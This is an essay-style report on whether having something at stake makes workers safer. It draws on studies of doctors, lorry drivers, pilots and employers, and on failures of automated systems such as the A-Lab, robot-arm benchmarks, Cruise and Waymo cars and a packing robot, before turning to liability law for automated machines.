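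The most drastic test took place in American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice. Family members treated there could sue, and so could active-duty patients treated at civilian hospitals. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared these groups in records covering nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They also tracked patients who had to go elsewhere when base hospitals closed. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less care and 22 per cent less diagnostic testing, with no evidence that they died or returned to hospital more often.

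The published article, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls this evidence "suggestive". Soldiers are healthier than most patients, so worse care might not lead to more deaths. When a soldier's family sues over treatment by a military doctor on base, the defendant is normally the government, so doctors there already had less to lose from a lawsuit.

Civilian doctors are also well protected. Engstrom reports that only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six claims with merit receives nothing. On those figures, about one in 60 negligently injured patients gets any money. The money usually comes from an insurer, which rarely raises a doctor's premium because of her own record. The studies therefore mostly measure the effect of small changes to an already small stake, so it isn't surprising that they often find no effect.

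The standard of care that doctors are legally held to may matter more than how much they stand to lose. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no sign that it got worse when states capped malpractice damages. If that is right, a landlord might gain more by telling his technician exactly which checks to do than by doubling the penalty for an explosion.

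### Lorry drivers' pay and property

A well-paid lorry driver has more to lose than a badly paid one if a crash costs him his job. In the 1990s the American haulier J.B. Hunt raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39 per cent, and its crash rate fell by about half. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) explains why this may not be strong evidence that having more to lose makes drivers safer. The firm had been hiring beginners, and the new wage let it hire experienced drivers instead. It also set out to keep only the safest of its existing drivers, who had meanwhile gained experience. The study included no comparable firm without a pay rise.

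Better pay could also reduce crashes without making anyone more afraid of losing a job. Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile. Some work fewer hours once they have earned enough, so they may be less tired. In a survey of 537 drivers, those paid by the hour were about 10 per cent less likely to have had a crash than those paid by the mile. But hourly drivers more often have regular routes and sleep at home, which could explain the difference. An analysis of 2018 data found more crashes at firms with above-average pay. The National Academies committee found no convincing evidence that the level or method of pay affects safety.

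Owner-drivers can lose a lorry they paid for in a crash, but they appear to break the limits on driving hours more often than drivers at large firms. After electronic logging became compulsory, inspectors still found violations of these limits in about 6 per cent of inspections of one-lorry businesses, against less than 2 per cent at the largest firms. Owner-drivers were especially likely to break the limits when freight prices were high. These differences don't show that ownership causes violations or that owner-drivers crash more often. Among 1,365 larger firms, those that relied heavily on owner-drivers had more violations of hours and maintenance rules but hardly any more crashes.

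Still, ownership could give a driver a reason to drive unsafely. Suppose a tired owner would lose a $500 load by stopping to sleep, and driving on adds one chance in a thousand of a crash that destroys his $150,000 lorry and kills a family. Leaving aside his own injuries and any insurance, he risks an expected loss of $150 to save $500. A court could order him to pay the family's relatives $5 million, which would raise his expected loss to $5,150, but only if he had the money. If the lorry is all he owns, the crash leaves him nothing to pay with, so the order doesn't change his expected loss.

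### Employers whose premiums rise with injuries

Employers in many countries pay higher insurance premiums if their workers claim for more injuries than is usual in the industry, a system insurers call experience rating. Even a small firm can have a substantial amount to lose. Neuhauser (2012) estimated that one $10,000 claim raised a small employer's later premium by about 16 per cent under experience rating, and by less than 1 per cent without it.

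*Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found moderate evidence from six studies that injuries become less frequent after an insurer introduces experience rating. Seven studies linked stronger experience rating to fewer and less severe injuries. WCIRB, the industry's rating bureau in California, later compared firms new to the system with similar firms outside it. Three years after the new firms' first adjustment, their claims had fallen by 17 per cent more than those of the other firms.

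But a firm can reduce its claims without preventing any injuries. A manager might persuade a worker with a crushed finger to take sick leave, or bring him back the next day to sit at a desk. Injured Workers Online, a Canadian campaign group, says experience rating encourages employers to suppress claims in this way. Neuhauser estimated that extending experience rating to more small firms would cut their injuries and costs by 8 to 16 per cent, and argued that this would be a real gain in safety.

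Ontario's experience illustrates the difficulty. The province greatly strengthened experience rating for all firms in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Most types of claim fell, including claims for permanent impairment, which are harder to hide than sprains. But the falls followed existing trends, and there were no exempt firms for comparison. The pattern across claim types also suggested to the researchers that firms may have been managing claims and costs.

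Deaths are a better measure because managers can't easily conceal them. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that American workplace deaths would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation insurance. Their estimate depends on a statistical model, but together with the fall in claims, it makes it likely that some of the gain is real. This is probably the strongest evidence that having more to lose makes work safer, but it applies more to firms, which can buy machine guards and training, than to the people who do the work.

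### Mistakes that people hide

The boiler technician who loosened a flue joint had a reason to keep quiet, because she feared for her licence, and something similar happens in hospitals. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied eight nursing units. She expected the better-led ones to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but they had higher recorded error rates. A researcher who didn't know these figures visited the units and found that nurses talked more openly about mistakes where the rates were high, so nurses in the other units were probably hiding theirs.

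Fear can also make people avoid difficult work. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced a claim, in which 36 per cent said they ordered more tests, 22 per cent avoided certain patients and 20 per cent avoided certain procedures. Very high stakes can make people perform worse. In an experiment in rural India, Dan Ariely and colleagues offered 87 people rewards for games of skill and memory, and those who could win about half a year's spending money did worst. The participants stood to gain rather than lose, but the prospect of a loss may impair a surgeon in the same way.

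Aviation has tried hard to stop people from hiding mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

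1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter for details. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others without saying who reported it.
3. They send back the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person reported.
4. They remove identifying details and put the account in a public database.

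The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who reported the violation within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the reporter must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence. So pilots still have a great deal to lose, but they risk less by admitting an honest mistake than by hiding it.

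NASA has received more than two million reports, many about mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. It is much harder to show that the reports have prevented crashes. People choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often the reported events happen. American airlines have become far safer since 1976, but they also have better engines, simulators and devices that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground.

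Denmark provides better evidence about reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that required people to report incidents but protected them from punishment when they did. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of incidents can't have risen sixtyfold in that time, so controllers must previously have left nearly all of them unreported.

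### People who risk their own lives

Drivers crash even though they usually risk injury themselves. American federal investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and attributed the last failure before the crash to a driver in about 94 per cent of them, though they did not mean that the driver was always to blame. A more telling comparison, from the National Academies, is between car and lorry drivers. When a lorry and a car collide, the people in the car are much more likely to die, yet an earlier federal study attributed 56 per cent of such crashes mainly to the car driver. However, lorry drivers are trained professionals, and this may outweigh any effect of being safer in a collision.

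These figures show that danger to oneself is not enough to prevent crashes, though people with nothing to fear might drive even worse. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with better protection take more risks, and so kill more pedestrians. Seat belts offer a test, because they give drivers less to lose in a crash. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws saved the lives of people in cars, and they found no significant increase in deaths among people outside them. The evidence on financial risk is also mixed. After New Zealand and Quebec replaced lawsuits over car crashes with no-fault insurance, some researchers found more deaths, according to Engstrom, but others found no effect in American states.

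On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. Sharing his passengers' fate gives a pilot a reason to be careful only if he wants to live, and this co-pilot did not. Such cases are very rare, so this one doesn't show that sharing the danger is useless in general.

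His other stakes may have made things worse, because the threat of losing his career, which was meant to keep unfit pilots out of the cockpit, gave him a reason to hide that he was unfit. Two weeks earlier, a doctor had suspected psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but neither the doctor nor the co-pilot told the airline. French investigators concluded that he probably feared losing his right to fly, and noted that he had no insurance to replace his income.

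### Incentive, selection and care

When people with more to lose have better safety records, at least three explanations are possible. The threat of loss may make them more careful (incentive). Careful people may be more likely to get and keep jobs in which they have more to lose (selection). Or people with more to lose may care about those they could hurt, regardless of what happens to themselves.

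J.B. Hunt's pay rise gave drivers more to lose, but it also changed who the drivers were. Separating the two effects requires following the same people before and after a change in pay. The economist Edward Lazear did this at an American windscreen-fitting firm that had begun to pay by the piece. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the rise came from existing workers doing more, and most of the rest came from changes in who worked there. Lazear measured speed, and nobody has studied safety with as good a design.

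Selecting safer workers can have a large effect on safety. At one large haulier, drivers who stayed were 65 per cent less likely to have a serious crash than those who left voluntarily, perhaps because safer drivers stay. At another, some drivers refused treatment for sleep apnoea, a disorder that leaves people tired during the day, even though they were risking their own lives and jobs. They had 3.7 times as many serious preventable crashes as healthy drivers. It hardly matters to the landlord whether a high wage makes his technician careful or attracts a careful technician. The difference matters for the machine, because a supplier can test many versions and keep the safest even if none of them has anything to lose.

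Care is the hardest of the three to measure, because a careful act usually also protects the person who does it. In a 2019 study, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff tried to contact the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money, even though they had more to gain by keeping a wallet with money in it. They were also more likely to contact the owner if the wallet held a key, which was useful only to the owner. This suggests concern for a stranger, though the researchers thought people also wanted to avoid seeing themselves as thieves.

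A penalty can even weaken such concern. When day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, about twice as many came late, and they went on doing so after the fines ended. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who ran the experiment, suggested that parents had come to see the fine as a price. A technician might come to see the penalty for a missed check in the same way, but poisoning a tenant is far more serious than collecting a child late, so the finding may not carry over.

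Every worker in these studies had some stake in doing the job well. The military doctors whose patients could not sue still had careers and reputations, and most of them presumably cared about their patients. A person with several reasons to be careful may behave much the same after losing one, but quite differently after losing them all. The weak results for doctors therefore don't show that a worker needs no stake. Strong results wouldn't show that a machine without a stake will be careless either, since stakes may help people mainly by overcoming tiredness, boredom and the wish to get home, none of which a machine has.

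The nearest human cases may be people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues asked such patients to draw cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money in the end. Healthy people learned to avoid the losing decks, but the patients kept choosing them. Later work found that some did so even when they could say which decks were bad. Damasio took this to mean that knowing about a loss is not enough if you can't feel it coming. But when Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the bad decks showed their losses from the beginning, similar patients did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have had trouble unlearning a first impression, and an engineer could test a machine for that fault without settling whether it has anything to lose.

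## How machines perform when physical conditions change

One way to test whether a machine has trouble unlearning is to get it used to an object in one place and then move the object. Researchers have run many thousands of trials like this with simulated robot arms, and many of the robots keep reaching for the old place.

If reliable work requires understanding, machines that lack it should fail in this way when conditions become unfamiliar, but they can also fail for other reasons. Suppose the boiler machine causes an explosion on its first propane visit. The cause may be a lack of understanding, if nothing in its software reflected the fact that propane collects near the floor. It may also be poor sensing, if its only gas sensor was at head height; inadequate testing, if its maker never tried it on propane; or a missing safeguard, if nobody fitted a device to block the spark when there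 was gas in the room. Several of these can be true at once. The cause matters because a second sensor is cheap and anyone can fit one, while an understanding of gases is much harder to add.

### Growing cucumbers and tomatoes

Growing plants is a fairly gentle test of how machines handle changing conditions. Since 2018, Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has held a contest in which algorithms run real greenhouses. In the first edition, five teams each grew cucumbers remotely for four months in a 96-square-metre compartment. Their software chose the settings for heating, ventilation, lighting, carbon dioxide, water and nutrients, while growers ran another compartment by hand. Only one team made more profit than the growers. In the next edition, with cherry tomatoes, the winner also outperformed commercial growers. Staff still did much of the work, including pruning the plants,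 picking the crop and measuring its growth, and the teams could adjust their software along the way.

Later editions of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge allowed less human help. All the teams in the third edition grew lettuce with "almost no interventions", according to LEDs Magazine's *‘Team Koala’ wins the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge for a second time* (2022). Informa Connect's *Teams Tackle Autonomous Dwarf Tomato Cultivation in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* describes the fourth edition, which asked five teams to grow dwarf tomatoes with no human intervention. Team IDEAS made the highest profit, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025). HortiDaily's *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that the team's plants were not very pretty after three months, but their converted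 yield, presumably scaled up to a full year, was 45 kilograms per square metre.

The best software coped with constant changes in the weather outside the greenhouse. But everyone expected those changes, and the building, equipment and crop stayed the same. The university's crop scientists also supplied simulators for the qualifying rounds, so some of the teams' knowledge of plants came from people. Plants respond over hours or days, which leaves time to correct a mistake, much as in a cement kiln, and even the worst mistake would only ruin some tomatoes.

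Where the software fell short, limited sensing may have been the cause. A grower walking through the greenhouse sees limp leaves, while a control computer mostly measures the air and water. The *Vertical Farm Daily* headline "Biofeedback is the future of autonomous greenhouse cultivation" sums up the lesson of the fourth edition. Biofeedback here means measurements taken from the plants themselves.

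Experienced growers made less money than the winning software, even though they surely understood cucumbers better in any ordinary sense. One possible reason is that software can weigh the cost of heat and light against growth every few minutes, while growers tend to keep to settings that worked last year.

### The laboratory that misread its powders

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders with robots. Every compound it tried in 2023 was one it had never made before. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it works:

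1. Researchers choose a compound that calculations predict to be stable. Software proposes up to five recipes, by analogy with recipes in published papers.
2. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, bake them in a furnace and grind up the result.
3. An X-ray machine scans the powder. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks, and two machine-learning models work out from the peaks which compounds are present.
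4. Another program checks the answer by Rietveld refinement, which means adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated peaks match the measured ones as closely as possible.
5. If the target makes up less than half of the powder, an algorithm proposes a better recipe and the robots try again.

The team reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted.

A group of chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London then went through the X-ray patterns by hand. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 results that the team had counted as full successes, and concluded that the lab had made no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

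The most common error was overlooking disorder. In an ordered crystal containing magnesium and nickel, each metal has its own places, whereas in a disordered one either metal may occupy any of them. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets lists only ordered versions because disorder is hard to calculate, but real crystals are often disordered, and chemists had already reported many such compounds. In 24 of the 36 cases, Leeman and colleagues found a known disordered compound and no evidence that the lab had made the ordered one. In 18 cases, the calculated peaks matched the measured ones very poorly. Five of the supposedly new compounds were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

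A solid-state chemist would have known about disorder, and before announcing a new compound she would have asked whether a known one could have produced the same X-ray peaks. The A-Lab heated a mixture of potassium, manganese and oxygen to 1,000 °C and reported a new compound, KMn₃O₆. But a known compound of the same elements, K₀.₃MnO₂, forms above 800 °C when potassium permanganate breaks down, and its main peaks match the measured ones well. The chemist would also have measured which elements were in the powder, and in what proportions. X-ray patterns can't easily distinguish atoms with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, so in some cases even an expert couldn't have identified the compound from the peaks alone.

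Palgrave told Chemistry World that the refinement was at a "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Ceder did not doubt that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in Nature, Szymanski and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. These 36 differ slightly from the 36 that the critics examined. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

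The two sides disagree less than it seems. In the corrected paper, a synthesis counts as successful if it forms either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, the lab succeeds when it makes a known disordered compound, even though it hasn't discovered anything. The two sides still disagree about some of the fits. The team says that in each of its 36 successes, only a model that includes the target fits the peaks satisfactorily, whereas the critics could often explain the peaks with known compounds.

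The software lacked understanding, but the system also lacked a measurement and a check against known compounds. Engineers could have added both without teaching the software any chemistry. People also wrote and reviewed the paper, and chemists make mistakes of this kind without robots. In July 2023 a team in Seoul announced that a lead compound called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Other laboratories soon traced the sudden drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples.

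In 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failed syntheses, the ingredients reacted too slowly. Chemists routinely regrind such a powder and bake it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the A-Lab's algorithm didn't have that option, whether or not it had the relevant knowledge. When the team did this by hand, they obtained two more of the compounds.

The lab is better protected against mechanical faults than against misread samples. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the robots stop when a rack jams or a sample spills, and the system alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras from bed. This works because a jam is easy to detect and stopping the lab harms no one. A misread powder is harder to catch because the result looks correct until somebody checks it.

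### Robots that reach for the old place

Researchers have far more systematic evidence about robot arms, nearly all of it from simulations. The robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The usual test, LIBERO, consists of tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket, and several models now succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where things start. A robot could therefore do very well by repeating memorised movements.

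Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *LIBERO-Plus* by changing one condition at a time. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of three of the ten models they tested.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera moved | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm starts in a different position | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
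| Lighting changed | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background changed | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Rewording the instruction did less damage than one might expect, apparently because the models made little use of it. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of ten tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the models still tended to pick up the soup.

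When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still reached for the salad dressing. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both.

The models seem to have learned which movement goes with which scene, and that stops working as soon as the scene changes. This looks like a clear failure of understanding, but part of the problem was the narrow range of the training. Fei and colleagues retrained one model on more than 20,000 varied examples. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the arm started in a different position.

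Some of the scores for changed instructions may be unreliable. As *RageVLA* (2026) explains, some of the software that runs LIBERO-PRO gives the robot the old instruction and then scores it on the new task, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would fail every time. Fei and colleagues changed the instruction together with the goal and still found success rates close to zero, so success probably does drop when instructions change, but the size of the drop is less certain.

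Newer models do better, but not on every kind of change. On LIBERO-PRO, the widely used model π0.5 succeeds in 0.75 per cent of changed tasks and in 20.8 per cent of trials with the objects' positions swapped. The model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) succeeds in 57.4 and 57.5 per cent respectively. It does worse than π0.5 when only the wording changes (73.3 against 95.8 per cent) or only the objects' appearance (60.2 against 96.0 per cent). This would make sense if π0.5 mostly repeats familiar movements, which still work when only the words or colours change.

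*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports a 45 per cent success rate across changed tasks and swapped positions combined, against 11 per cent for π0.5. *ASPIRE* (2026), which uses the language model Claude Opus 4.6, reaches 95 per cent on one group of changed tasks and 45 per cent on another, where it always failed to open the middle drawer. The model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) is also recent but still brittle. It succeeds 98.4 per cent of the time on the original tasks, 8.8 per cent when objects move and 5.0 per cent when the task changes.

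On LIBERO-Plus, the success rate of the model in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) falls only from 99.0 to 82.5 per cent without special training for the changes. Its weakest result is 70.2 per cent, with a moved camera, compared with 81.7 per cent in *GreenWAM* (2026). *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 per cent when the arm starts in a different position, the hardest change for many of the 2025 models, but only 60.9 per cent with a moved camera and 58.4 per cent with a changed layout. No single model is best under every change, so a buyer would have to consider which changes are likely in his building.

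*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) was a broader test that ran seven models through 93,800 trials with 22 kinds of disturbance, including a partly covered camera, delayed commands and faulty readings of the arm's position. Success rates fell from between 79 and 97 per cent to between 40 and 63 per cent. Covering part of the camera's view lowered success the most on average, to about a third of the normal rate. Irrelevant text in the instruction made two models fail almost completely but harmed the other five much less.

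The strength of a disturbance also matters. π0.5 kept 67 per cent of its normal success rate with mild motion blur, 36 per cent with medium blur and 0.5 per cent with strong blur. A supplier who tested only mild blur would have had little warning of the near-total failure under strong blur.

A person whose view was blocked would know that she couldn't see, and would move her head or stop. These scores don't show whether a robot does anything similar, because a robot that stops safely and one that knocks over the bottle both count as failures. For work that can hurt people, the difference between those two failures may be the most important one.

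The tests also leave out much of what a worker knows about materials. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 42 kinds of disturbance, but none changes an object's mass, friction or stiffness. A robot could do well on all 42 and still drop a full bottle because it had only lifted empty ones.

People also fail at first when their view shifts, as robots do when a camera is moved. In a classic experiment, people wearing prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, miss when they reach for something or throw a ball at a target. They usually correct this within a few dozen attempts, then miss on the other side for a while after taking the glasses off. The robots in these tests get no such practice, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but a person who reaches for a bottle and closes her hand on nothing notices at once.

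### The car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road against the lights. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent later reconstructed what its software had inferred:

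1. The software detected the woman on the crossing. She had already walked through the car's lane, and it predicted that the two of them would not collide. The car drove on at about 19 miles an hour while she stood in the next lane.
2. The other car hit her, and she fell into the Cruise car's path. The software lost accurate track of her and began to brake only a fraction of a second before the impact.
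3. Because its estimate of her position was wrong, the software classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, not the front.
4. After a side impact, its rules were to pull over out of the traffic. The car moved off, reaching between 7 and 8 miles an hour.
5. A camera on the left side showed her legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify them as part of a person or keep track of them.
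6. The car stopped again when one of its wheels turned at an unexpected speed, apparently because it was on her leg. The software treated this as a mechanical fault.

The sensors were mostly good enough, but the software did not infer that someone who was in front of the car a moment ago and can no longer be seen is probably under it. Babies begin to grasp during their first year that things continue to exist out of sight. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have realised that some kind of collision had occurred and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also concludes from the first two steps that a driverless car should recognise an accident happening beside it and respond.

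Testing on the road could easily have missed the fault. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were in a similar case. This works even if the software cannot locate the person who was hit. A car that stays put after a collision may block an ambulance or cause a second crash, but a person can look at the cameras and decide when it is safe to move.

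The comparable human failure happened a few seconds earlier on the same street, when the driver who first hit the woman did not stop. That driver presumably knew what had happened, and the fear of punishment, which is supposed to make drivers careful, was a reason to leave. In the United States, drivers flee after roughly a fifth to a quarter of the crashes that kill pedestrians.

### The man and the box

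In November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable packing centre in South Gyeongsang, South Korea. He worked for the robot's supplier and was checking a sensor that had been giving trouble before a test run. The robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, grabbed him with its arm and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

A police official told the Associated Press that this was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence, only a machine that picked up boxes and put them down. Another said that security camera footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably set the machine off. The robot had no means of detecting a man. If the second official was right, it correctly detected the box he was carrying, and news reports around the world were wrong to say that it had mistaken him for one.

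A person stacking boxes would have seen a colleague holding one and waited, but safeguards can prevent such a death even if the robot doesn't understand this. Factories have long used fences with gates that cut the power when opened, and light beams that stop the arm when someone breaks them. If checking a sensor requires power, the international standard for industrial robots provides a manual mode that limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second, and a switch that stops it if the worker lets go or squeezes too hard. Any of these, in place and working, would probably have saved the man who was killed. Guarding was missing here, as it was when a transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams in 1979.

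Machines with human drivers kill people in much the same way. Forklifts kill dozens of workers a year in the United States, and many of the victims are on foot. The drivers know what a person is, but that doesn't help if a tall load blocks their view or they are looking the other way. The usual remedy is again a barrier that separates people from machines.

### When the road is closed

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 of its robotaxis because of how they handled road-closure signs. In such recalls, the company normally sends new software to the cars instead of calling them into a garage.

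A driver who sees "Road closed" knows that the sign is there for a reason, such as a trench, wet concrete or people working. That knowledge helps her decide what to do when the sign has blown over or blocks only half the lane, or when a worker waves her past it. If a car's cameras miss the sign, the car has a sensing problem. If the software reads the sign but still plans a route through the closed section, perhaps because its map shows an open road, the problem is closer to a lack of understanding. Either problem could put the car in the trench, but the remedies would be quite different.

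An earlier Waymo recall has a clearer cause. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup within minutes of each other. Nobody was hurt. The cars' sensors had detected the pickup, but Waymo explained that its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. Anyone who understands towing knows that a towed pickup follows the tow truck whichever way the pickup faces. On the understanding view, a reliable worker needs this kind of causal knowledge.

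The second crash is an example of one software fault affecting a whole fleet. Shared software also lets one update correct every car, and Waymo updated all 444 cars it recalled. No one can correct all human drivers at once, and they have long been crashing at road works. Almost 900 people died in such crashes in the United States in 2022.

Understanding a danger doesn't protect a driver who doesn't know it is there. On a rainy night in September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home in Hickory, North Carolina, when his navigation app directed him over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. No barriers blocked the road, and Paxson, who had no way to see that the bridge was missing, drove off the edge and died.

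Waymo's good overall record includes the miles its cars drove with these faults, so a good average can hide a weakness in one uncommon situation. An update may not remove that weakness. The three cars that drove into a construction zone before California's freeway ban, five months after the June recall, suggest that the update did not cover every kind of closure. Road crews could also report each closure electronically, so that a car would receive the report before it reached the sign. Human drivers would benefit too, through their navigation apps. If a crew forgot to send the report, the car would still depend on reading the sign.

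## Who is held liable when an automated machine causes harm

If a robotaxi missed a "Road closed" sign and killed a worker in the trench behind the sign, the car would lose nothing and could not answer for the death. But a court could make the company pay, a regulator could withdraw its permit, and a prosecutor could charge one of its staff. The law might in this way make people answerable for what the machine does and give them a stake in preventing harm. That will make the work safer only if those held liable could have prevented the death and have enough to lose.

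### One death and three kinds of claim

Robert Williams's death at the Ford plant in 1979 shows what lawyers look for after a robot accident.

To win a negligence claim, the dead worker's family would have to show that someone owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused his death. A supervisor who sent him up the rack without checking whether the vehicles were live might have been negligent, as might an engineer who fitted no sensor or warning bell. The court asks what a careful person in that job would have done, which is fairly easy to answer for a supervisor but hard for an engineer whose machine learned its behaviour from examples.

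Under product liability law, if the vehicle was defective and the defect killed Williams, its maker has to pay, however careful the maker was. This is called strict liability because it does not depend on proof of fault. California's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1963 in the case of a man whose home workshop tool threw a piece of wood at his forehead. The family still has to prove a defect, though, and American courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which reopens much of the argument about whether the maker was careful.

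An employer must usually pay when an employee negligently injures an outsider in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. When its own workers are injured on the job, an American employer normally pays fixed benefits regardless of who was at fault, and in exchange the workers generally cannot sue it. Williams's family therefore sued the manufacturer, although his employer, Ford, had not taught him the tagging procedure.

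Replacing a boiler technician with a machine would take away one of the tenants' legal claims. If a technician negligently poisons someone, the heating firm that employs her is liable. A machine is not an employee and cannot be negligent in law, so the family has to prove that it was defective or that a person was careless. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that a firm using an autonomous machine in place of a human helper should be liable as it would be for the helper. The group proposed judging the machine by the standard of a human worker until machines did the job better, and by the standard of other machines after that. A boiler machine could then fall below the standard even if it outperformed every human technician.

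### Software as a product in the European Union

European lawmakers have instead widened product liability. The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. Suppose the boiler machine fills a flat with carbon monoxide and a tenant dies. Under the new rules, her family's claim would go roughly like this:

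1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as the machine's logs. If the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the machine was defective.
2. The family shows that the machine did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court presumes a defect if the machine obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
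3. The family shows that the defect caused the death. The court presumes this if the harm is typical of that defect.
4. If the technology makes any of this excessively difficult to prove, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely.
5. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions or prove one of several defences.

Under EU law, a maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software that it still controls, including an update it sent or a safety update it failed to send. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and it owes the full amount even if a third party's carelessness contributed to the harm. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer.

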